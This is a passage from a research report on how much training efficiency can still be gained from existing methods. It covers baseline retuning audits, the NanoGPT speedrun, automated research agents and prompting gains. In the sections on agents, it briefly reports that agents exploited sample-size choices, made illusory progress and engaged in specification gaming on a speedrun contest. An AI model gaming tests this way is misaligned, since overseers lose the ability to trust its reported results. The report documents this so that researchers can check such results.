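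Audits like this use a lot of experimental compute. Tuning one LSTM took about 1,500 trials, and trying every combination of five values for six settings would have taken 5⁶ = 15,625. Running 1,500 trials is feasible for a network of this size, but nobody can train a frontier model that many times, so developers have to tune small models and extrapolate.

### An image network from 2015

ResNet-50 is an image classification network that many later papers used as their baseline. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) changed only its training recipe. Accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, rose from 76.1% with the standard PyTorch recipe to 80.4%.

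Much of this gain took extra compute, because the best recipe went through the training images 600 times instead of 90. A shorter recipe used 100 passes and images 160 pixels wide instead of 224. Compute per pass grows roughly with the number of pixels, so this recipe used about (100 / 90) × (160 / 224)² ≈ 0.57 times the compute of the old one, and it still reached 78.1%. That means 2.0 of the 4.3 points came with less compute than before. The remaining 2.3 points required the best recipe, which used about twelve times as much compute as the shorter one.

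The new recipes also contain inventions from after 2015, such as training on blends of two images, and a loss function that Wightman and colleagues adapted themselves. Researchers in 2015 couldn't have used this recipe, so the 4.3-point gain doesn't show how badly they tuned their network. Later inventions can still be included when estimating what remained in 2021, because most of the ingredients had been published by then and combining them with an old network is research on existing methods.

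Wightman and colleagues trained the network with their middle recipe using 100 random seeds. Accuracy ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, so chance could explain a published difference of 0.2 points between two methods, but not one of 4 points.

They also showed that a comparison can be unfair even when both methods use identical settings. ResNet-50 beat DeiT-S, a Transformer of similar size, by 79.9% to 79.6% when both used the recipe they had tuned for ResNet-50. It lost by 79.2% to 80.4% when both used a recipe tuned for DeiT-S. The fair comparison gives each network its own best recipe, and DeiT-S then leads by half a point.

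The gain from retuning can be specific to the test. Wightman and colleagues chose their recipes using the same ImageNet images on which they measured the headline figure, which tends to inflate the result. When they trained the old and new versions further on five other image collections, the new version's advantage was between 0 and 0.7 points. Some of those tests left little room for improvement, but the full 4.3 points still overstates the general advance in image recognition.

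### Film recommendations and the Netflix Prize

Matrix factorization predicts how a user will rate a film by giving each user and each film a list of numbers and combining the two lists. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, reran it on MovieLens 10M, a collection of film ratings on which researchers had reported five years of steady progress. Other researchers had reported an error of 0.8197 for one version of matrix factorization. Rendle and colleagues got 0.7633 from the same method, marginally better than the best new method's 0.7634. They lowered the error to 0.7485 by adding refinements that were already about ten years old.

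Rendle and colleagues retuned only the old methods this carefully, and they acknowledge that the newer ones might improve too. The experiment therefore shows that the old methods could be improved, but not which method is best.

Repeating runs with new seeds would not have exposed the problem, because a bad set-up gives consistently bad results whatever the seed. One paper reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for the older method, while the error from setting it up badly was about 0.056, more than 100 times as large.

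The same method had a very different history in the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, which ended in 2009. The errors contestants reported for plain matrix factorization fell from about 0.93 to below 0.90, and a change of test set accounted for only about 0.007 of the drop. Rendle and colleagues attribute the contrast to incentives. The contest rewarded lower error however a team achieved it, while academic journals and conferences favor new methods. If they are right, there will be more room for improvement in academic baselines than in methods that somebody was paid to improve.

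### A digit network from 1989

In a 2022 blog post, "Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now", Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The original images are lost, so he used similar ones. He kept the data and the network's size fixed while he modernised the training, then tried more data separately.

| Training | Errors on 2,007 test images |
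|---|---|
| 1989 recipe, 7,291 images | 82 |
| Modern loss function | 87 |
| AdamW added | 72 |
| Slightly shifted images added, 60 passes instead of 23 | 43 |
| Dropout and a simpler activation function added, 80 passes | 32 |
| 1989 recipe, 50,000 images, 100 passes | 54 |
| Modern recipe, 50,000 images | 24 |

Modern technique alone removed 61% of the errors but took 3.5 times as many training passes. More data alone removed 34% and used about 30 times the original training compute. If the two gains were independent, together they would leave about 21 of the original 82 errors (82 × 0.39 × 0.66). Karpathy got 24 with both, so the gains overlap only a little.

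He did not measure the gain from a larger network. A small image Transformer of about the same size did worse than the 1989 design, and he thought many later inventions help only in much larger models. After the changes in the table, he was running out of easy ideas and expected further progress to need a bigger network and more computing power. For this small task, there were many existing methods to try, but they seemed to run out quickly with the model's size fixed.

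Some of the gain was probably achievable in 1989. Dropout and AdamW did not exist, but anyone could have shifted the images by a pixel. That step, with the longer training it needed, accounts for 29 of the 50 errors removed, although it might have removed fewer without AdamW. Sixty passes would have lengthened training on the original workstation from three days to about eight.

These figures are rough. Karpathy judged each change on the test images, so he could have favoured changes that happened to suit them. The count of 32 errors is also uncertain by about √32 ≈ 6, just from chance in which images are in the test set. The exercise is easy to repeat, and Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) has turned it into a lesson for students.

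### How weak baselines inflated claims about optimizers

Wen and colleagues did a much larger audit of optimizers. Several earlier papers had run AdamW with settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW trained a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. A new optimizer reported to be twice as fast as the untuned version may therefore have been no faster than the tuned one.

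A baseline can also be weak because of details that nobody lists as settings. Sophia's inventors, who claimed a 2x speedup for their optimizer, tuned AdamW's learning rate. But their software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than with proper shuffling. In Wen and colleagues' set-up, Sophia had no significant advantage in models under half a billion parameters.

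To tune every optimizer properly, they changed one setting at a time, kept any value that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and went round again until nothing helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and data. For six more they searched only the settings whose best value had shifted with scale. Models with 1.2 billion parameters were too expensive to search in this way for every optimizer, so they fitted a formula for each important setting h,

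h = a × N^(−b) × D^(−c) + d,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and a, b, c and d are constants. They compared losses only at the end of training, since the curves of two optimizers can cross several times on the way.

Muon's remaining 1.1x speedup at 1.2 billion parameters brought no benefit on ten practical benchmarks, where AdamW averaged 67.2% and Muon 67.0%. NAdamW, a small 2016 modification of AdamW's predecessor, was about as fast as Muon at this size.

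The finding that the lead shrinks is less certain than the finding that the baselines were weak. Wen and colleagues checked their formula for AdamW against a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, and it came within 0.003 of the best loss. They did not report the same check for Muon. If the formula suits Muon less well, unequal tuning caused some of the shrinkage. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* found a steady 1.4x lead with settings adjusted for width, which is consistent with that explanation.

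They also extrapolated to 7 billion parameters and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW. This prediction deserves little weight because the curves come from 16 runs, none above 1.2 billion parameters. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) argues that fitting a separate curve to each optimizer is too unstable for such comparisons, and the results for Muon at 30 and 72 billion parameters in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* suggest the opposite of the prediction.

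### Repeating the comparison in 2026

Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, again found a gain of about 10% for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. The two teams overlap, so this is not an independent replication. When they held the overall size of each weight matrix constant during training, the gain over AdamW rose to 20–30%. This simple change recovered part of the lost advantage. It also reduces the retuning needed, because the best learning rate varied by a factor of only about 1.4 across model depths and widths, compared with 2 to 4 before. They also report a lower loss than AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but they chose the settings for both runs by hand, so that comparison doesn't meet the standard of their own audit.

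A separate team followed the procedure more closely on very small models. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 combinations of settings for each optimizer, repeated the best with five seeds and did not use the test data until the end. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs when both optimizers trained on the same amount of data, but AdamW did better on both language models when training time was equal, because Muon processed data at less than half the speed.

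That slowdown is weak evidence about large models. Muon's extra arithmetic, estimated as T × m / B, is up to 5 × 384 / 4,096 ≈ 47% for a model of width 384 with 4,096 tokens per batch, compared with 0.5% in the example based on Llama 405B. Akhtar and colleagues also used a basic implementation. Their tuning result is more general. With one setting picked at random, Muon's result was on average 13.7% worse than its best, and AdamW's was 7.5% worse. With the best of ten random settings, the gaps were 0.7% and 0.1%. A small equal tuning budget therefore favours the method that is easier to tune, so an audit should report results for more than one budget.

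Muon's lead in small models looks secure. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) also finds it at 60 million parameters with learning rates tuned for both optimizers. It is still unclear whether the lead lasts in larger models. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests several reasons it might shrink, including that larger models may learn to do part of the optimizer's work themselves, but doesn't reconcile a decline with the steady 1.4x. The survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists as an open question whether small experiments can predict how optimizers rank at large scale.

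Even careful benchmarks disagree. Semenov and colleagues (2025) found that two other optimizers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to Semenov's smaller batches, which contained 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, compared with at least 400,000 in their own. The two teams agree more closely on the size of Muon's gain than on its ranking. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), both found a gain of around 10% for Muon at their larger scales.

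### What an audit does to a forecast

Suppose five independent improvements appeared over five years, each with a published gain of 2x over the same undertuned baseline. Multiplying the gains gives 32x, or one doubling a year. If retuning the baseline alone gives 1.43x, each improvement is worth only 2/1.43 ≈ 1.4x. Together they give 1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4x, so the forecast for new methods should be about half a doubling a year.

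The retuning gain partly offsets this, but it counts only once because all five papers used the same weak baseline. This 1.43x gain adds half a doubling, which raises the combined gain to about 7.7x. Forecasts based on the measured performance of whole models avoid this error because they don't rely on claims in papers. But they do include past gains from tuning, which can't continue at the same pace once the tuning is good.

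Even the single gain of 1.43x may no longer be available to some laboratories. Wen and colleagues note that developers of large models now commonly fit formulas for how the best settings change with scale. A laboratory that already does this well has most of the gain, even if published papers use weak baselines.

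## Measuring how far a fixed training task can still be improved

Each paper chooses its own baseline, and a weak one distorts the comparison. In a contest on a fixed task, everyone has the same data, hardware and goal, and a change counts only if it beats the best version so far, with all of that version's tuning. The dated list of records then shows how much improvement people have found and how fast they found it.

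The best-documented contest of this kind is the NanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan, the developer of Muon, began in 2024. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips to train a small language model on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. They try to reach a loss of 3.28 (a perplexity of about 27) on text not used in training, as quickly as possible. The first entry, Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model from 2019 (124 million parameters), took 45 minutes.

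The rules in Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) allow almost any change to the network, the optimizer or the code. Contestants may not alter the stream of training or validation text, or use certain compiler settings that save a few seconds of training but can make preparation take more than half an hour. Results vary by chance from run to run, so contestants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss is low enough.

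### What the records consist of

In April 2026, a researcher at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, classified every record in the contest by where its idea came from, with help from Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. By then, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup | Doublings |
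|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7x | 2.7 |
| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | 3.0x | 1.6 |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6x | 0.7 |

The same researcher also judged how deep each idea was. Shallow ideas, such as adopting a library or adjusting a setting, and moderate ones, which take some expertise, together gave about 21x. The deep ideas and the one breakthrough, Muon, gave the remaining factor of only 31 / 21 ≈ 1.5x.

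Record 12, for example, cut the time from 7.2 minutes to 5.03 with a shallow, imported change. In a Transformer's attention layers, each token draws information from earlier tokens, and the work grows with the number of pairs the program compares. The old code split the text into pieces of 1,024 tokens and compared all the pairs within each piece. The new code handled about 64,000 tokens at once with FlexAttention, a newly released part of PyTorch. FlexAttention lets a programmer specify which tokens can draw on which others, and it skips blocks of pairs that the pattern excludes. Comparing every token with all earlier ones in a text of 65,536 tokens takes about 2.1 billion comparisons. Limiting each token to the previous 1,024 reduces that to about 67 million. The contributor mostly just moved the program to FlexAttention, but the label "shallow" leaves out its developers' considerable work.

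Record 62 took more imagination. A language model keeps a running list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds its results to that list. The first numbers come from a lookup table with one row per token. Record 62 added a second table for pairs of neighbouring tokens, so that the model has information about "New York" as a unit. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, far too many to give each its own row, so a fixed formula, called a hash, assigns each pair to one of a much smaller number of rows. Some pairs share a row, but looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic, and the program can add the result at every layer.

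METR counts record 62 as a deep invention, but it combines an idea from 2017 with parts of Engram, a design by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. New combinations of published techniques still count as existing methods, so existing methods produced at least 6.7 × 3.0 ≈ 20x of the total speedup, and probably somewhat more.

Muon alone cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, a 1.26x speedup. Measured in doublings, that is about half of the total speedup from invented ideas. About a third of the 57 records after the first 20 were also inventions, but together they gave only about 1.3x (1.6 / 1.26), or a little over 1% each.

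The large share of imported ideas is partly due to the starting point. Karpathy had reproduced a 2019 design, and most of the first 20 records updated it with components that leading developers already used. A laboratory that already had those components would have gained nothing from adopting them again, so the later records are a better guide to what it could still find.

### How fast the records fell

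The pace has varied so much that a single average would describe none of the periods well. The table counts doublings of speed.

| Period | Record time | Doublings | Doublings per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 → 2.99 minutes | 3.9 | 0.51 |
| February to early July 2025 | about 3 minutes | about 0 | about 0 |
| July 2025 to March 2026 | 3 → 1.43 minutes | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| March to June 2026 | 85.6 → 79.7 seconds | 0.10 | 0.04 |

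By June 2025, contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun had achieved a 15x speedup in eight months, then almost none in the next five. The record had fallen to 2 minutes 20 seconds by the time *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* appeared, and it fell even faster over the following months. The plateau had made it reasonable to conclude that the task was almost finished, and a reader who commented on the post had thought so.

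*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes behind the recovery, with a rough estimate of the time each saved. None saved more than about four seconds. One of the largest gains came from training on only the first 2,048 tokens of each document, which kept a single long document from dominating a training step. Another came from using YaRN, a published method, to let attention layers look further back as training progressed. Adopting a newer attention library, Flash Attention 3, saved about three seconds.

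The person who contributed most of these changes did not work in AI and had been looking at language models in their spare time for about six months. That suggests many improvements were still available during the plateau, and that progress was slow because few capable people were working on the task. The evidence isn't conclusive, since nobody knows how many people tried and failed in the first half of 2025. Still, five months without improvement were a poor reason to think that existing methods could yield no further gains.

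The slow stretch in 2026 deserves the same caution. The record was 81.2 seconds in May and 79.7 in early June. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* then reported 77.5 seconds from the company's automated research system, and Wang (2026) reported the same result as 77.34. A company's own timing is weaker evidence than an accepted record, so the table stops at 79.7. Including Recursive's result would raise the latest pace only to about 0.05 doublings a month.

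Differences this small are also hard to measure. In February 2025, Jordan re-timed the existing record under new rules, and the same program took 3.8 seconds longer, which is more than the 3.5 seconds the latest record had saved.

### What an improvement costs in labour

A record list shows how quickly improvements were found but not how much work they took. In July 2026, METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied about 16 hours of work for each further 1% reduction in training time. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. A language model's estimates of the effort behind recent records gave a similar figure.

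Getting from 3 minutes to 1.43 takes about 74 successive reductions of 1%. At 16 hours each, that is about 1,200 hours, or seven months of full-time work. Contributors spread this over fourteen months, so if the estimate is even roughly right, all the progress since early 2025 took about as much labour as one person working half-time. A laboratory could easily assign ten people to this task, so the pace of the contest is a poor guide to how fast a determined group would go. Ten people would probably not go ten times as fast, though, because they would often test the same ideas.

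The hours of work needed for each 1% improvement seem to have stayed about the same as the task became more optimized. METR found this surprising, since easier improvements should come first. A steady number of hours would suggest that possible improvements are not close to running out. But the hours cover only successful contributions, so if contributors now try more ideas that fail, the total work per improvement may have risen unnoticed. Later contributors may also have had better AI tools, which would mask part of any increase in difficulty.

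### Saving time is not always saving FLOP

The speedrun measures training time in seconds, while a compute-equivalent gain normally counts arithmetic operations. Keeping the chips busier can reduce training time without reducing the number of operations.

Jordan's figures allow a rough separation of FLOP savings from faster processing over the first eight months. Karpathy's version processed 10 billion tokens in 45 minutes, or 3.7 million a second. The three-minute version processed 0.73 billion, or 4.1 million a second. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 13.7, while processing speed rose by a factor of only 1.1. If the number of operations per token had stayed the same, nearly all of the speedup would have come from using fewer FLOP. That assumption is imperfect because contestants also changed the network, adding operations in some cases and removing them in others.

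Over a longer period, faster processing matters much more. METR cites Parker Whitfill's estimate that training to GPT-2's level on the same hardware has become 707x faster since 2019, and Hans Gundlach's estimate that it has become about 75x cheaper. Both put the improvement in FLOP efficiency at about 1.6x to 1.7x a year, which compounds to between 27x and 41x over seven years. If that range applies to Whitfill's total, the remaining factor of 17x to 26x came from running operations faster, with techniques such as shorter number formats and attention code that makes better use of the chip's memory.

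It isn't always obvious which kind of gain a change produces. In 2025 contributors stored more values as 16-bit numbers. The speedrun post lists this as a machine-learning improvement, but it made the operations faster without reducing their number. The post lists a new routine for multiplying a matrix by its own transpose under engineering, but the routine does save FLOP, because the result is symmetric and the chip can compute half of it and copy the rest.

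Both kinds of gain are equally useful to a laboratory with a fixed set of chips. Under a legal limit on training FLOP, faster code would let a developer reach the limit sooner but not train a better model within it. A forecast that applied the full 31x under such a limit could overstate the gains from existing methods.

In a similar contest, the speedup also came partly from using less data and partly from processing it faster. Contributors trained nanoTabPFN, a small model that makes predictions from tables of data. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* reports that they cut training time from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, an 81x speedup, while using 22x fewer artificial datasets. The remaining factor of about 3.7x (81 / 22) comes from processing each dataset faster.

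### Automated search

If labour limits the pace, AI agents could speed it up considerably. A fixed task suits them well because a program can score every attempt automatically. Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) has an agent edit the training code of nanochat, his small open-source language-model project, run an experiment and keep the change if the result improves. In about 700 experiments, the agent found about 20 changes worth keeping, or about one in 35. Together they cut training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a factor of 1.12, with an average gain of 0.6% per change.

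Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger search. The company, which trains AI models and builds tools for them, let two agents, OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (with Opus 4.7), work for two weeks on a separate track of the speedrun. On this track, contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. The agents completed about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. The best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

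The agents worked largely with other people's ideas. Claude Code's best recipe used Contra-Muon, a variant that another contestant had published, and the agent found this variant only because staff had restarted the agent after it stopped working. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or move an agent off an idea it had fixated on. In one phase, the agents had to propose ideas that passed a novelty check, and none of those ideas beat the baseline.

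The agents also repeated some familiar mistakes. When an agent tried a new optimizer, it didn't always retune the learning rate first, so it sometimes gave up on promising methods too early. Prime Intellect gives the Shampoo family as an example, and in the last round both agents' best recipes included SOAP, a member of that family. The agents also kept adding components and rarely removed any. When Claude Code tested its final recipe by leaving components out, it saved about 20 steps, a third of its eventual lead over the human record.

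In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported a second experiment, with 153 runs, 18 models and no internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The best human claim, still awaiting acceptance, was 2,600 steps. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after 8.7 days, closing about 82% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human claim. Each run used eight H200s, so Fable 5's run took at most about 1,700 chip-hours to reach that result. Opus 5 closed 54% of the gap and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

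In May, GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps. In August, without public records to consult, it got down to only 3,234. The August run was also much shorter and had none of the human help the May run had, so the two results are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that much of the agent's success in May came from building on other people's improvements.

Nearly all the models found similar ideas, and the strongest did better mainly because they tested them more carefully. They repeated borderline experiments with several random seeds and retried rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. Opus 5 beat its own best result by retuning a setting it had already explored under an older recipe. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that hurt the result individually but improved it together. Kimi K3 removed two components from its previous best recipe when a new component made them unnecessary. The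 value of an existing technique evidently depends on what else is in the recipe, so testing each technique once on its own can miss some of the remaining improvements.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. This matters less for research on existing methods than for AI research in general, because most of the speedrun's history consists of combining and retuning known techniques. Of the 77 records METR classified, four name an agent as a co-contributor, and none of those four contained a deep idea. One of the agents, Station, found that the compiled program had not been applying a setting for months. Finding undetected mistakes like this is also part of the research that remains in existing methods.

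### When agents are cheaper than people

To compare agents with people, METR proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR spent more than $10,000 on six agent runs that started from the record of 85.56 seconds. The horizons were between $0 and $3,000. At $2,500 per 1% improvement, a horizon of $3,000 means the agent matched a human up to an improvement of about 1.2% and then fell behind.

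GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR re-tested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and METR judged about 70% of the best models' changes to be good enough for the speedrun's maintainer to accept. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost in most runs, partly because the agents had access to four machines throughout and used them inefficiently. More automated labour would do little to help a laboratory that was already short of compute for experiments.

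Chance findings become a serious problem when agents can run thousands of experiments. If an agent tests 200 useless changes and each has a 1% chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%. In its August experiment, Prime Intellect required eight runs with fixed seeds and a margin that reduced the chance of a lucky pass to roughly one in a thousand. It added these restrictions after agents in earlier trials exploited being able to choose how many samples to use.

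Results also differ widely between tests. Prime Intellect cites NanoGPT-Bench, by the company Intology, in which agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days. Fable 5's 82% came from a newer model in a longer run on another track. In Prime Intellect's own experiment, two runs of the same model typically ended 54 steps apart after 24 hours. The company continued only the most promising run of each model, so the published results look better than a typical run would.

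### Agents' ideas are less varied

Thousands of agents would find improvements faster only if they tried different things. Tang and Yang studied this across science as a whole. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 research areas, using five agent designs and five language models. They converted each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the distance between two ideas u and v as

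d = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|),

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as the ideas differ more. The average distance between ideas from the same research area was 0.554 for the agents and 0.599 for human papers, a difference of 7.5%.

Using several models helped only a little. Ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, still closer together than human papers. Tang and Yang found a larger difference between agents and humans when they measured how far ideas moved from the five papers the agents had started with. Although the agents were explicitly told to be novel, their ideas were 0.322 away on average, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited the same literature.

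Four of the five models were fairly small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas, so the problem doesn't seem limited to weak models. But the measurement covers only what the ideas are about. Nobody tested whether they worked, and an unusual idea can easily be a bad one. The human papers had also been filtered, because someone had to think each one was worth writing up, while the agents' ideas had not.

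Agents that stay close to known work can still be useful for research on existing methods, such as retuning an optimizer, which calls for nearby variations. They are less suited to finding a neglected technique that few recent papers mention, because they start from the current literature and tend to return to it. Because they stay close to known work, doubling the number of agents would also probably less than double the rate of discovery.

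### Limits of the speedrun as evidence

Like histories of revived techniques, the record list leaves out failed attempts. Automated search could help, since agents can log everything they try. Prime Intellect published the logs of its 10,000 runs, including the failures.

Another difficulty is that the speedrun's code and discussions are public, so a model could have learned a winning technique in training even if it had no internet access during the test. METR notes that starting from the latest record prevents agents from copying a later one, but relevant ideas may still be in the research papers they were trained on. Newer models have been trained on more of those papers, which may explain part of Fable 5's lead. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) avoids this problem by having agents reproduce a known improvement from an earlier record's code, with or without hints. The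 score then measures how well an agent can carry out existing ideas, which is a large part of the work, but not whether it would have found them.

Contestants can also fit their methods too closely to one target. They have judged every record on the same validation text and, in the main contest, on a machine with the same eight chips. In 2025, they saved about 1.5 seconds by changing the number of certain adjustable weights from 64 to 56 or 72. The reason is uncertain but probably involves how those weights are divided among the eight chips. Such changes may not help at all outside the contest.

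Jordan concedes that some of the techniques probably won't work at larger scale. In his test, the October 2024 version trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to GPT-2's level 2.5x more cheaply than Karpathy's baseline. That result is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

Agents can exploit a fixed target through specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated rules while defeating their purpose. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* tested agents in July 2026 on another contest, to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip as quickly as possible. It reports both a record by Anthropic's Fable model and specification gaming. Someone has to inspect such results before counting them as algorithmic progress.

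### A contest limited by data

The speedrun also assumes that training text is plentiful and time is short. The Slowrun, a contest by Q Labs, instead limits the training data and ranks entries by the lowest loss they reach. It has tracks with different amounts of compute, including one with two hours on eight H100s and one with practically no limit.

Training on the same text many times would waste time in the speedrun, because the model learns more from new text. The Slowrun has no new text, so repetition can help if the contestant keeps the model from memorising the text. Training several models and combining their predictions can also make use of spare compute. According to Q Labs, the successful approaches differ substantially between the tracks. A technique that is useless under one limit can therefore be valuable under another, so an estimate from the speedrun of how much productive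 research remains would not carry over to a slowdown in which data ran short before chips did.

The Slowrun's results also need converting before they can be compared with a speedup, because equal percentage cuts in time and error can represent very different speedups. Recursive's two results in June 2026 are an example. The company cut the speedrun time by 2.8%, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. On the nanochat autoresearch task, which fixes a small compute budget and measures the error, it also lowered the error by 2.8%, from 0.9372 to 0.9109. Recursive reports that the second result is equivalent to reaching the old error 1.3x faster, which is about nine times as large an improvement as the first when measured in doublings of speed.

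For the Slowrun, converting an improvement in loss into a compute-equivalent gain depends on how much additional compute helps when the text stays the same. It usually helps less than it would with new text, so the same improvement in loss converts to a larger compute-equivalent gain, as it does when a scaling curve is flatter.

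## Measuring what can still be gained from trained models

Contestants in the speedrun and the Slowrun train a new model for every attempt. Researchers can also get more out of an already trained model, often without changing its weights (parameters). This work could continue during a pause on frontier training, and most of it costs far less than a large training run.

### Ways to improve a fixed model

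The cheapest way to get more from a trained model is to improve the prompt, the text it receives. A prompt can include worked examples or an instruction to reason before answering. Tools such as a calculator, search engine or program interpreter let the model look up facts and run code. The software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, connects it to those tools, stores intermediate results and determines when the model runs again. The harness can also use more computation per answer by letting the model reason for longer or make several attempts.

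Extra attempts at a problem help only if there is a way to pick out a good one. If a model solves a problem in 10% of independent attempts, twenty attempts include at least one correct solution with probability 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%. The true figure is usually lower because real attempts often fail for the same reason. A user who picks among the twenty at random is still right only 10% of the time. A programmer can run each candidate against tests. For questions with short answers, a program can select the most common answer, which works when the correct answer appears more often than any single wrong one.

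Fine-tuning means training the model further, usually on a small amount of specialised data. It changes the weights, and a training pause may forbid it, so an estimate should count its gains separately.

### Converting a gain into training compute

The researcher tests the model without the addition, then with it, keeping the tasks, reasoning setting and time limit the same. Only one thing should change at a time, because gains can overlap. The researcher also records the tokens, time and money each task takes.

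Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert the difference into a compute-equivalent gain. Few developers train a whole series of models to measure this directly, so researchers usually need a rough rule. If r times the compute adds D points to a test score, and the addition adds d points, then

gain ≈ r^(d/D).

On one mathematics test, using about 200 times the compute added 20 points, and a better way of training a program that checks solutions added 8. The better training was therefore equivalent to using 200^(8/20) ≈ 8 times the compute. A flatter scaling curve makes the same method look more valuable. If 200 times the compute had added only 4 points, the 8-point improvement would count as 200^(8/4) = 40,000 times the compute.

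### Step-by-step prompting

The best-known gain from a fixed model came from adding one sentence to its prompt. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested a GPT-3-class model from OpenAI on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. Adding "Let's think step by step" before each answer raised the model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, a harder set, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

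Accuracy on MultiArith depended on the exact wording of the prompt. "Let's think step by step" added 61 points, bringing accuracy to 78.7%, while "Let's think" alone gave 57.5% and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%. *Large Language Models are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automatic search for better prompts, which found a longer sentence that reached 82.0%, a further gain of only 3.3 points. Prompting could still do better, since Kojima and colleagues got 93.0% with eight worked examples that included the reasoning.

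Step-by-step prompting did not improve accuracy on every task. On a test of common-sense questions, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it seemed to rise from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when Kojima and colleagues changed the wording that asks for the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without step-by-step prompting and 52.3% with it. The apparent gain of 42 points came from a badly worded baseline prompt. The gain on MultiArith remained after the same check.

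Reasoning also makes answers longer, by up to 10 times according to Davidson and colleagues, who put the compute-equivalent gain at about 9x on two mathematics tests. Take a model with 70 billion parameters that needed 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A 9x gain saves a developer 8 × 5.9 × 10²³ ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of further training. Inference takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so lengthening an answer from 100 tokens to 1,000 costs about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The extra inference uses up the saving after about 37 billion answers. A research team will never ask that many questions, but a popular service might. (A larger model would also cost more per answer, which moves the break-even point further out.)

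### How much the gain depends on the task

Davidson and colleagues applied their method to published results for many "post-training enhancements", which include both fine-tuning and additions that don't change the weights. Most were worth more than 5x. The table shows some of their estimates.

| Addition | Fine-tuning, as a share of original training compute | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
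|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | None | About 2x on two tests, over 26x on another | 5x to 50x |
| Step-by-step reasoning | None | About 9x on two mathematics tests, over 67x on a letter puzzle, less on others | Up to 10x |
| An agent that searches through possible programs | None | Over 10x on a programming test | About 80x |
| Toolformer, a model that uses a calculator, search and other tools | About 0.1% | None to over 20x | No increase |
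| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | About 0.05% | Over 26x on a mathematics test | About 200x |

A single figure for a method's gain can mislead because the gain varies between tasks. Toolformer's tools gave gains of over 20x on factual and mathematical questions and over 7x on another set of questions, but no significant improvement in translation, even though one of the tools was a translator. The average therefore depends on the mix of tasks. If work is split evenly between tasks that gain 20x and tasks that gain nothing, the average is about 2.2 doublings, or 4.5x.

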